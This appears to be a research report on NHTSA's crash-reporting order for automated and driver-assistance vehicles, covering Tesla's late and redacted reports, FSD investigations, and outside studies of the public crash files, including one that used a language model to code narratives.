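NHTSA published no incident list, dates or count with the warning, and did not name a company. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) mentions local reports that a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building in late May. Other videos reportedly showed Waymo cars blocking an ambulance and driving through a police scene. These examples support the warning but are too few to show how common the problem is or whether the cars share a fault. Outsiders have to trust NHTSA's judgment that there is a pattern, whereas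 in the 2024 case they could look up the number of each crash report it cited.

NHTSA sent the letter to every automated-vehicle developer listed in the Order, according to Silicon Canals, so the Order helped the agency identify which companies to contact. NHTSA promised to schedule meetings by the end of July to hear what the developers proposed, and it threatened enforcement against those that failed to address significant safety concerns. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) incorrectly presented the end of July as the deadline for solutions. It is unclear what the developers proposed at the meetings, or whether NHTSA has opened a formal investigation as a result.

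### Planned standards for driving behavior

The same month, NHTSA described plans for federal standards on how driverless cars must behave. It would first ask the public and industry to help identify "behavioral competencies", then develop tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Morrison hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* adds that the agency is drafting its first major safety guidance for these developers since 2017.

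Such standards could reduce the need to wait for incidents. A manufacturer must ordinarily recall a vehicle that fails a federal safety standard, even if the failure has never caused a crash. If NHTSA could show that a car failed a school-bus test, it would not have to collect enough violations to establish a defect.

The standards would not replace incident reports, though. Tests cover only the situations regulators think to include, and the law requires them to be objective, which is hard for something as varied as an emergency scene. The school-bus fault appeared with a routine software release, so a test would have caught it only if Waymo had repeated the test on that version. A test of the car alone could still have missed the January failure, when the remote worker gave the wrong answer.

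By the end of July, NHTSA had announced only that work on the performance requirements had begun. In the same notice, *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), NHTSA said that before the Order it learned of automation crashes "in an ad hoc manner", from the media, local authorities or companies that chose to contact it. It still learns of most illegal school-bus passes and blocked ambulances this way, unless it already has an investigation open.

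## Tesla Full Self-Driving: late, redacted and missing reports

Unlike illegal school-bus passes, serious crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems are covered by the Order. But Tesla reported some of these crashes months late, may not have reported others at all, and withholds its account of what happened from the public. These problems affect reports on both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable system that can also turn at intersections and respond to traffic lights. Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it at all times.

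### Reports filed months after the crash

On August 19, 2025, NHTSA opened an audit query (AQ25002) into whether Tesla was reporting crashes on time. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 reports. Many of the crashes had happened several months or more before Tesla reported them, although most were serious enough to require a report within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla filed many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis.

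Tesla also seems to have filed reports in batches. Seven of the report numbers run consecutively from 9709 to 9715, and more than half of the 123 fall between 9686 and 10160. Waymo's reports on crashes in December 2024 and May 2025 have numbers on either side of that range, so Tesla probably filed most of the listed reports in the first half of 2025. An analyst who sorted crashes by filing date could have mistaken this backlog for a sudden deterioration in Tesla's software.

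Tesla told NHTSA that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem. Whether this excuses the delays depends on when Tesla had notice of each crash, because the reporting deadlines run from then. If a car's data never reached Tesla and nobody else told the company about the crash, Tesla had nothing to report. The excuse is much weaker if the data was on Tesla's servers and its software failed to flag it, since NHTSA counts vehicle data as a form of notice.

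In NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent on September 25, the agency therefore asked when Tesla first had notice of each crash. It also asked about three possible reasons for late or missing reports:

- **Outages.** NHTSA wanted a chronology, going back to August 2021, of interruptions to the flow of telemetry or to the database tools Tesla used to find crashes.
- **Faulty vehicle modules.** Preliminary information suggested that communication problems with one or more modules in the cars had affected some of the reports. NHTSA excluded modules damaged in the crash itself, so this was a different problem from the broken antennas it had found in the Autopilot investigation.
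- **Unreported consumer claims.** NHTSA had received allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes with Autopilot or FSD on, and that Tesla might not have reported them. It asked for a list of every such crash.

The consumer claims could damage Tesla the most, because a telemetry fault cannot explain a failure to report a crash that a customer had described to the company.

NHTSA then dropped its request for the list. In its revised *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), dated October 10, the agency instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its telemetry does not corroborate. Tesla could answer by describing a policy, without revealing how many crashes were missing. The answer would still be useful, because under the Order an allegation is enough to give a company notice. A company that waited for its telemetry to confirm a customer's account would be applying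 a stricter test than the Order allows, and would miss the crashes in which the telemetry had failed.

The revised letter also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which Tesla had reportedly blamed on a drunk driver. NHTSA understood that Tesla was going back through older data that its systems had not searched properly, and asked whether it had finished. Tesla needed to do this to find the crashes it had already missed, because repairing the data collection would help only with future ones.

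NHTSA originally wanted answers by November 6, 2025, but the deadline had moved to January 16, 2026, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), which concerns another Tesla case. It is unclear what Tesla replied or whether NHTSA has closed the audit.

### When the cameras cannot see

Tesla took about seven months to report one of the most important FSD crashes, which killed one person on November 28, 2023. It reported the crash on June 27, 2024, and the next day began developing an update to the software that checks whether the car's cameras can see properly.

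On October 17, 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of how FSD performs in glare, fog, airborne dust and similar conditions. It did so because of four reports under the Order. According to InsideEVs, one described a fatal crash.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document closing that evaluation, explains the suspected failure. FSD relies entirely on cameras to perceive the road. Tesla's cars once used radar too, but the company began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla also introduced a *degradation detection* system, meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

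In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to recognize common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's replies to its questions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA has defined the alleged defect as the failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, not the failure to detect the other vehicle. As in the Autopilot case, the focus is on whether the driver could compensate. Even an attentive driver may not know that the cameras' view is impaired. People see better than cameras in some kinds of glare, so a driver who can still see the car ahead may assume that FSD can detect it too.

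NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002) on March 18, 2026. This took 17 months, more than twice the agency's current eight-month target. The case now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The summary table lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. Tesla told NHTSA about two of them. Information on the other seven came from Order reports or the media, and NHTSA gives an Order report number for each.

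NHTSA had no consumer complaints on file when it closed the preliminary evaluation, according to its list of complaints in the case. As with Waymo's collisions with gates and chains, NHTSA found a pattern through the Order that its older sources had not shown. Drivers may not have complained because they could not tell why the car had failed to brake.

#### Why nine is a minimum

Tesla told NHTSA that "internal data and labeling limitations" had prevented it from consistently identifying and analyzing crashes in which FSD was on. In the document opening its engineering analysis, NHTSA said it believed these limitations could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period, but it did not explain them or estimate how many crashes were missing.

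The gap makes it impossible to calculate a reliable crash rate and risky to compare software versions. If Tesla became better at identifying FSD crashes over time, newer versions could appear more dangerous even if they were safer.

The audit query does not resolve the problem either. Only one of the seven report numbers in the visibility case is also among the 123 late reports, and it is too low for a report filed in June 2024. NHTSA's list of late reports therefore seems to omit the fatal crash, even though Tesla reported it seven months late.

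#### What the update might fix

Tesla analyzed the nine crashes and concluded that its updated degradation detection might have affected three of them if the cars had had it at the time. NHTSA is concerned that the updated system also fails to detect poor visibility or warn drivers properly. In March 2026, nearly two years after Tesla started work on the update, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. The agency was also examining six more recent crashes that might be related.

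On July 2, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, many with several parts. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asked for:

- monthly mileage since July 2024, divided by driving mode, including FSD, Autopilot and manual driving;
- every crash in reduced visibility in which FSD was on at any point from 15 seconds before the crash to its end;
- how often the detection software missed poor visibility and how often it raised a false alarm;
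- the reasons for a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime;
- background material on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

NHTSA considered that document particularly relevant to design changes and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive, but the contents are not public.

The request about false alarms may be more informative. NHTSA also asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking and slowdowns related to poor visibility, and whether this had made the software miss more real problems. A detector that reacts to every patch of glare would annoy drivers and might brake unnecessarily, but a less sensitive one would usually miss more real problems. Ford faced a similar choice when it made its cruise control ignore stationary objects at high speed.

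NHTSA also asked Tesla whether 15 public statements and videos accurately represented FSD. In one, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". If drivers believe that, they have less reason to take over in fog.

Tesla was due to reply by August 12. NHTSA extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including the one for the list of crashes (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). It is unclear what Tesla has since provided or whether NHTSA has reached a conclusion.

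### Red lights and wrong lanes

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened another preliminary evaluation (PE25012), into FSD breaking traffic laws. This time, most of the evidence came from consumer complaints. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents and sorts the reports into three main groups, with some reports in more than one.

| Alleged behavior | Complaints | Order reports | Media reports |
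|---|---|---|---|
| Running or mishandling a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Only 14 of the 58 incidents were crashes, which injured 23 people and killed none. Eleven of the crashes appear to have been reported under the Order, and the other three in complaints. If NHTSA had relied on the Order alone, it would have missed more than three-quarters of the incidents, but it would still have known about six crashes in which a Tesla on FSD drove into an intersection against a red light.

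Complaints work much better for this failure than for poor visibility, because a driver can easily tell when the car has run a red light. NHTSA mostly lacks them for robotaxis, which have nobody in the driver's seat to notice and report a mistake. But complaints are unverified, and they depend on drivers knowing that they can report to NHTSA and bothering to do so. A driver who expects FSD to make mistakes may just take over without reporting it.

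Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA learned this partly by working with the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority, and it took the cluster as a sign that the problem might be repeatable. This is sensible because inattentive drivers are spread over many intersections, while software can make the same mistake wherever the lights and lanes are arranged the same way. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there, but a correction for one intersection could leave the underlying fault in place elsewhere.

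NHTSA is examining whether FSD makes some moves too unexpectedly for a driver to supervise, which could be a defect even if the driver was paying attention. Some of the FSD reports describe a car that stopped at a red light and then drove off, or changed into an oncoming lane with little notice. In the Autopilot investigation, by contrast, many drivers had five seconds or more to react to an obstacle.

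By December 3, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports under the Order and 4 media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for similar incidents in its own records, the number of miles driven with FSD on, and a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation.

Tesla struggled to find the incidents. It searched its records for words that people might use to describe a traffic violation, but most of the results were irrelevant and staff had to read them individually. In January 2026, Tesla still had 8,313 records to review and could get through about 300 a day. It expected to prepare the more detailed answers for 10 incidents a week. If nobody has labeled the records in advance, a company may be unable to say quickly how often a failure has happened, even if it has far more information than its regulator.

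NHTSA extended the deadlines several times, with the last answers due on April 17, 2026. According to NHTSA's later extension memo, Tesla did not have the agreed data for every incident and was to write a detailed narrative for those without it. NHTSA would have to rely partly on Tesla's own descriptions, as in the later Autopilot crashes. It is unclear whether the agency has since closed the case or upgraded it.

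### What the public cannot see

In its report on a fatal crash in Batavia, Illinois, Tesla redacted the narrative and the other two fields that a company can ask NHTSA to withhold. On March 25, 2026, a Tesla turning left hit an oncoming pickup, and a passenger in the Tesla died. The public version still gives the car's speed as 24 miles per hour, describes its movement as a left turn and lists the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". It also shows that Tesla has video, telemetry and data from the car's event recorder.

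Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*, identified the crash by matching this report with police and media accounts. The report did not show whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot because the software version was redacted. Lambert reasoned that it was almost certainly FSD, because basic Autopilot cannot turn left onto a cross street. This reasoning is persuasive, but it does not establish whether the software or the driver decided to turn in front of the pickup.

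The redactions make it even harder to tell whether two crashes share a cause. In 2026, two Tesla drivers died in separate crashes after their cars had stopped on freeways, one in Florida and the other in Mesa, Arizona. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) reports that another vehicle hit the stationary Tesla from behind in the Mesa crash. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) notes that Tesla reported driver assistance was engaged in both cases but redacted the reasons the cars had stopped. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the software stopped both cars for no good reason, which would be an alarming class of failure, or whether the stops had unrelated causes, such as one driver falling ill and the other car breaking down.

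In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported that an ongoing investigation had linked Tesla's systems to three more deaths. The federal records showed that Tesla had reported a system as engaged, but not whether it had contributed to the crash. Matching records with news reports is also a poor way to find minor failures, because journalists and police write much more about deaths than about scraped bumpers.

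A report that driver assistance was engaged does not establish that it was at fault, as a crash in Katy, Texas, shows. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla reportedly using driver assistance hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. NHTSA began a special crash investigation, one of nearly 50 involving Teslas and driver assistance since 2016 (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). The NTSB then found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Redacting a narrative can therefore also hide facts that favor Tesla.

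Tesla also redacts the crash descriptions for its Austin robotaxis, which had been in at least 14 incidents by February 2026 (Electrek, 2026). Anyone can read in a Waymo report that a gate was closing as the car approached and look for similar crashes, but Tesla's redactions prevent this.

NHTSA can still read the redacted narratives. Companies can also ask it to keep their replies during an investigation confidential. Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reports that in July 2025 NHTSA asked Tesla about its robotaxi service, including the size of the fleet. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for its entire reply, so no public version exists. If Tesla published every narrative, outside researchers could help look for patterns, but NHTSA would learn nothing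 more about crashes that Tesla had failed to identify.

### The senators' letter

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised both problems in a letter to NHTSA on June 16, 2026, published by Senator Markey's office (2026). They were responding to a Reuters investigation of Tesla's claims that FSD is much safer than human drivers. The senators objected to several of Tesla's methods:

- It compared its own crashes with air bag deployments to national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a much broader category.
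- It compared its cars with the average vehicle on US roads, which is older and has fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, whereas the Order uses 30 seconds.
- It relied on telemetry that can fail in severe crashes.

The first three choices affect Tesla's published statistics but not what it must report under the Order. For example, if a driver switches off FSD 10 seconds before a crash, Tesla can leave the crash out of its safety figures but must still report it to NHTSA if it meets the other conditions. A telemetry failure can affect both the statistics and the reports, because Tesla cannot count or report a crash it does not know about.

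The senators asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, fleet size and incidents that do not end in a crash, such as traffic violations and blocked emergency vehicles. NHTSA had rejected mileage and near-miss reporting three weeks earlier in its replies to the consultation. But it had already asked Tesla for FSD mileage in the traffic-violation case, and it asked again in the visibility case 16 days after the letter, so it evidently needs the figures.

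The senators also asked why NHTSA lets Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes. That phrase overstates the redactions, since the Batavia report disclosed the car's speed, its movement and the status of the system. They had better reason to ask whether NHTSA uses its power to reject confidentiality claims. They wrote that Tesla is the only company that regularly makes such claims about these crashes, which, if true, suggests that other companies can publish their narratives without serious commercial harm. The text stays hidden while a claim is pending, so a slow review keeps it from the public just as a decision in Tesla's favor would.

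The senators asked for answers by July 6. It is unclear whether NHTSA or Tesla has responded.

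## What researchers have extracted from the public crash files

Researchers outside NHTSA have to work from the public version of the reports. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had redacted nearly all the Level 4 narratives they read at least in part, and some completely. Many studies have still used the files. Most describe the circumstances of crashes or compare automated cars with human drivers, and few look for failure classes.

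### NHTSA's warnings

NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets with a long list of cautions. Some vehicles record and transmit more crash data than others, first reports may be unverified, and the data don't include miles driven. NHTSA also warns against assuming that the reports are statistically representative of all crashes.

The files themselves also have problems. Under earlier versions of the Order, companies sometimes classified a Level 2 system as an ADS or the reverse, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct this. NHTSA adds a field called Same Incident ID to link updates and duplicate reports of the same crash, but it may be missing or wrong if a company entered the vehicle identification number incorrectly. Reports filed since June 16, 2025, are in separate files with different fields, so anyone studying the whole period has to combine the two sets.

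NHTSA uses the reports to choose crashes for follow-up and to spot emerging trends. It can tolerate most of these flaws because its investigators, unlike outside researchers, can ask the company what happened.

### From 3,773 filings to 2,450 crashes

Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) shows how much cleaning the ADS files need. Jang combined the old and new files, which then ran to August 2026, and reduced them in five steps.

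| Step | Records left |
|---|---|
| All ADS filings | 3,773 |
| Keep only the latest version of each report | 3,336 |
| Keep only crashes with the system confirmed as engaged | 3,253 |
| Remove crashes in parking lots | 3,031 |
| Merge reports of the same crash | 2,668 |
| Remove incidents that the narrative rules out | 2,450 |

The last step removed 218 incidents that, according to their narratives, were not crashes, happened on private property, or happened when the system was no longer engaged.

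Researchers disagree about how to merge duplicate reports. Teoh and colleagues wrote that the Same Incident ID field works at the level of the company, not the crash, and asked NHTSA to change it. Jang found that the field already linked 149 groups of reports from Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and 139 from Waymo and Transdev, the contractor that handles its test drivers. Only five other pairs of duplicates remained. The field therefore seems to work well when two companies report the same crash, but it may work less well when two cars from the same company collide, which was the concern of Teoh and colleagues.

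*Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a study of how to predict injury severity, instead compares possible duplicates by their timing, the vehicles' movements, what the car hit and the worst injury. This can catch duplicates that lack a correct ID, but it might also merge separate crashes that look alike. That would be a serious error in a search for recurring failures, because those are the crashes the researcher is looking for.

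Jang's parking-lot filter makes sense for a comparison with police records, which usually exclude private property. But it removed 222 reports, and many chains and gates are in parking lots. One narrative Espeland quotes describes a car hitting a hanging chain inside a parking lot. Teoh and colleagues also excluded cases where a parking gate arm struck a car, which they did not consider crashes.

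### Driverless, towed and empty cars

The reporting form has a field for the car's type of driver or operator. Waymo enters "None" when nobody is at the wheel, while Cruise always entered a remote operator. Of the 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024 with the value "None", 455 involved Waymo, so a researcher who used that value to select driverless crashes would be studying almost only Waymo. Including remote operators raises the total to 576 and lowers Waymo's share to 79%, but it may also include cars that a person was steering remotely. Jang therefore uses both definitions.

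Teoh and colleagues judged that 37% of the crashes with a remote operator were, or might have been, serious enough for a police report, compared with 17% of those with no operator. All of the first group were Cruise's and all of the second were Waymo's, so this coding could easily make some other difference between the companies look like evidence that remote operation makes crashes worse.

Towing is also a misleading sign of damage. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Damage is unlikely to explain this difference, because the automated car is usually standing still when another vehicle hits it. Fleet operators recover any car that cannot resume driving itself, and the only problem may be a sensor that a bump has knocked out of calibration.

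If any tow makes a crash count as severe, backing crashes appear to make up 10.3 times as large a share of automated cars' severe crashes as of human drivers'. For same-direction sideswipes, the ratio is 2.2. If only a tow of the other vehicle counts, no backing crashes remain and the sideswipe ratio falls to 0.34. The same towing practice also affects which ADS crashes must be reported to NHTSA within five days, since a tow-away still triggers that deadline.

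Finally, robotaxis often drive empty. The form has no field for the number of people in the car, but its seat-belt question includes an option for no passenger. Using that option, Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among crashes severe enough to compare with police records, 28.1% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 65.6% of those involving human drivers. Excluding empty robotaxis raised the driverless figure to 43.8% and narrowed the gap from 37.5 percentage points to 21.8, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of it.

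The adjustment is imperfect because cars with passengers may take different routes, at different times, than empty ones. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, as Teoh and colleagues note, unless robotaxis add to traffic. But it is not evidence that the software drives better.

### Two differences in the mix of crashes

Jang mainly asked whether automated cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers, a question that can be answered without mileage data. Jang took the data on human drivers from the Crash Report Sampling System, NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes. That sample ends in 2024, so Jang could compare only 828 of the 2,450 incidents.

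The Order covers many bumps that human drivers would never report to the police, so Jang used two methods to remove them. One kept crashes with at least a suspected minor injury, an air bag deployment or a tow. The other kept those that a reasonable person would have reported, which Teoh and colleagues had judged by hand. Jang accepted a difference only if it appeared under both methods, every definition of towing and both definitions of driverless operation. Two differences passed:

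- **Turning across another vehicle's path**, as in a left turn in front of oncoming traffic. These crashes had 0.23 to 0.46 times the share that they have among human drivers' crashes.
- **Single-vehicle crashes**, such as hitting a fixed object. The ratio was 0.19 to 0.56.

(Both ranges use the broader definition of driverless operation.)

The second result is more reliable. Jang used a language model to classify the crashes, and could check its single-vehicle category against the form's field for what the car hit. The model had put too many crashes in that category. The form has no coded field for turns across a path, so as a rough check Jang counted every collision between vehicles that involved a left turn or U-turn. The automated cars' share of these crashes was below the human share in the simpler comparisons, but above it once Jang reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions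 in which automated cars drive.

A smaller share does not necessarily mean a lower rate. If other drivers ran into robotaxis more often, every other kind of crash would make up a smaller share of the total, even if the robotaxis drove no better. The studies that use mileage also indicate lower rates here. For example, Teoh and colleagues found 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers.

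But Waymo's collisions with chains, gates and the utility pole were also single-vehicle crashes, so one of the categories in which automated cars look best includes failures that led to two recalls.

Jang also estimated how often automated cars run into the vehicle ahead, using a method called *quasi-induced exposure*. The method treats struck vehicles as a rough sample of traffic, then divides the number of times a group of vehicles strikes others by the number of times others strike it. For human drivers in rear-end crashes, the ratio is 1. For driverless cars in severe rear-end crashes, it was 0.12, or about one strike for every eight times another vehicle struck them.

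The method gives misleading results if a car's own behavior, such as the hard braking that NHTSA investigated at Cruise, causes others to hit it. Jang saw no sign of this, because automated cars were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This is weak evidence, since a car hit while braking hard is still moving.

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) provides better evidence. Of the driverless cars that were rear-ended, 78% were stopped, 13% were moving at a steady lower speed and 9% were slowing down. Unnecessary braking therefore probably explains only a minority of these crashes, although some of the stopped cars may have had no good reason to stop.

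### How a language model coded the narratives

Jang gave each narrative to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, along with the company's name, the report number and a fixed set of instructions. The model had to choose from set answers, including 11 crash types, and use only what the narrative supported. It had to answer "unknown" when the narrative didn't give the answer, and quote the words it relied on to judge whether a crash was serious enough for the police. Jang then compared its answers with the coded fields the company had filled in, which the model never saw.

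| Field | Incidents scored | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| On a public road | 2,607 | 0.996 |
| Injury severity | 623 | 0.979 |
| Towed because of damage | 659 | 0.956 |
| Air bag deployed | 1,050 | 0.953 |
| System engaged at impact | 2,605 | 0.933 |
| Striking or struck | 1,604 | 0.867 |
| Lighting | 1,050 | 0.856 |
| Car's movement before the crash | 2,583 | 0.830 |
| Crash type | 1,685 | 0.744 |

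The highest score is the least informative, because Jang had already removed crashes coded as occurring in parking lots. A program that always answered "public road" would have scored about as well.

The score for whether the system was engaged is hard to interpret too. The model disagreed with the form in about 174 incidents, and Jang excluded 174 because the narrative indicated that the system was not engaged at impact. The form and the narrative could both be right in these cases, because the Order also covers crashes in which a driver took over within 30 seconds before impact. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) likewise notes that a model reading police narratives is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with an official code.

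The most worrying errors were about which vehicle hit the other. According to the coded damage, the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them (27%) that way. Its overall accuracy was still 0.867 because the automated car is usually the one that gets hit.

Jang attributes these errors to the narratives, which operators write from their own point of view. The model's instructions may also have contributed. The model was instructed to ignore fault, but the definition of a struck car included one that was "lawfully-proceeding" when the other vehicle made contact, which could lead the model to consider fault. Jang could distinguish the two explanations by rerunning the model without that phrase.

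Either way, this error would badly harm a search for failure classes, because crashes in which an automated car hits something are the most likely to involve a software fault. For the rear-end analysis, Jang avoided the problem by using the coded damage instead of the model's answers.

Companies also record facts elsewhere on the form that they leave out of the narrative. The model classified some crashes as too minor for a police report because the narrative omitted a fact that would have made them reportable. This happened in 7.5% of crashes with an injury, 17.9% of those with an air bag deployment and 46.3% of those in which the form listed a police agency. These figures are minimums, since Jang could not count omissions from narratives that included some other serious feature. Comparing the narrative with the form's coded fields would probably not have revealed Cruise's omission, because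 those fields mostly cover a crash's circumstances and outcome, not what the car does afterward.

Jang also edited 50 narratives to test how the model rated whether a crash was reportable. Adding an injury, a police visit or another relevant fact raised the rating in at least 94% of cases. Edits that should have made no difference changed the rating in about 18% of cases, and renaming the operator changed it in 14%. Anyone using such a model to compare companies should therefore remove the company names from the narratives first.

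Despite these errors, language models may be the only practical way to read so many narratives. Teoh and colleagues coded theirs by hand and called that method unsustainable as fleets grow. Jang's categories are a bigger limitation than the errors for finding failures, because they come from police records and put a chain, a gate and a lamppost together. A model could instead group narratives by what the car failed to avoid, and a person could check the groups. Missed cases would matter less than in a comparison of risk, because a handful of similar crashes is enough to justify an investigation.

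### Reading the narratives by hand

NHTSA's own analysts came closer to finding failure classes. The 1,493 crashes in Wiacek's and Espeland's presentations included 144 in which a car drove forward into something other than a moving vehicle. In 77% of these, the car hit a stationary or miscellaneous object. Espeland's categories for these crashes included chains and gate arms, debris, and objects that scraped the underside of the car. Each category could be a failure class or contain several. But the team presented its results in early 2026, months after Waymo's barrier recall, so it may already have known to look for chains and gates.

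NHTSA (2026) also describes a search of 1,043 Level 2 crash reports from July 2021 to August 2023, in which staff found 43 crashes whose unredacted narratives indicated a loss of control. Outside researchers could not repeat this search for Tesla, which withholds its narratives. The Autopilot investigators had put 92 crashes from the last year of that period alone in their low-traction group, so the two teams presumably used different criteria. Even with the full text, the number of crashes counted under a type of failure depends on how readers define that type.

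### Clustering and association rules

Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, searched for patterns without specifying them in advance. They started with 2,703 Level 2 and ADS records up to July 2024 and kept 2,380 after cleaning. They identified duplicates by repeated report numbers. This removes updates to a report but not separate reports of the same crash by two companies, so they probably still counted many Cruise crashes twice.

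They first used *k-means clustering*, which divides records into a chosen number of groups so that each record is as close as possible to its group's average. To measure closeness, they turned every category into a number, which is questionable because the numbers are arbitrary. If Honda is 1, Jaguar 2 and Tesla 3, a Honda counts as closer to a Jaguar than to a Tesla. The algorithm produced four clusters, one made up mostly of Level 4 crashes and three mostly of Level 2 Teslas. The files already separate Level 2 crashes from ADS crashes, so much of this result was not new.

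Next, they looked for *association rules* within each cluster, of the form "if A, then B". They ranked the rules by *lift*, which compares how often A and B occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

*lift = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))*

This produced 9,165 rules, almost four times the number of records. The top rule in the Level 4 cluster was that if Zoox, a robotaxi company, reported a crash on a dry road, the car was a Toyota. This was true every time, while Toyotas made up only about 7.5% of the cluster, so the lift was about 13 (1 / 0.075). The rule describes Zoox's choice of test cars. Another rule linked Tesla crashes in cloudy or rainy weather to wet roads. A third linked reports from telemetry to Teslas with deployed air bags, as expected, since an air bag deployment is one of the main events that makes a Tesla send crash data.

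Palit and colleagues also concluded that automated driving systems in Jaguars are prone to rear-end collisions. Waymo uses Jaguars and has a large fleet, so one would expect many such reports even if its cars were unusually good at avoiding these crashes. The method describes the circumstances of reported crashes, and partly how companies report them, but it does not identify failure classes. The researchers did not analyze the narratives in depth, although that is where most clues about a failure would be. (Developers can cluster their own logs, which contain far more detail.)

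Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, used reports to California's DMV instead of the Order's files. They sorted 322 crashes into 24 standard scenarios with 98.1% accuracy, using fixed rules and no language model. In about a third of the crashes, a vehicle ran into the back of one that had stopped.

Unlike Palit and colleagues, they also investigated causes by tracing the events that led to 15 intersection crashes. In nine, a human driver had run a stop sign or a red light. But they analyzed only the human drivers' behavior, so they could not have found a fault in the automated cars. The crash reports may not support further analysis, since they seldom include the reason the software acted as it did.

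### Crash rates

Unlike the other methods, studies that use mileage can compare risk. Teoh and colleagues estimated that Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers, based on 64 crashes over about 50 million miles. That is enough data to estimate the overall rate fairly precisely, but not the rates of rarer crash types. For example, Waymo's estimated rate of collisions with cyclists was 19% above that of human drivers, but this was based on only three collisions, and the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times the human rate.

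Kusano and colleagues (2025), at Waymo, studied crashes over 56.7 million miles and divided them into 11 types. According to Jang, they found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Estimates for rare crash types should improve as mileage grows. Waymo had reported a total of 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

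The same work summarizes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Claims do not depend on how an operator words its narratives, so they are a useful check on the other estimates.

Other companies publish little or no mileage, but California collects some. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used figures reported to the state's Public Utilities Commission, which covered about 1 million driverless miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise. In San Francisco, Waymo's crash rate was below a benchmark for human drivers, and Cruise's was significantly above it. This difference gives a regulator good reason to examine Cruise more closely, but NHTSA could not have learned from it that Cruise's cars could misjudge the path of a vehicle close behind,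 or drive on with a pedestrian underneath. A low overall rate can also hide a recurring fault, as Waymo's did while its cars kept hitting chains and gates.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), where Teoh and colleagues work, also called for better federal monitoring in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers want NHTSA to mark one main record for each crash, use standard codes for damage and crash type, record who or what was driving just before impact, require mileage by month and location, and prohibit companies from redacting an entire narrative. The limit on redaction would help most with finding failures. A more detailed code for the object struck, which is not on their list, would also help.

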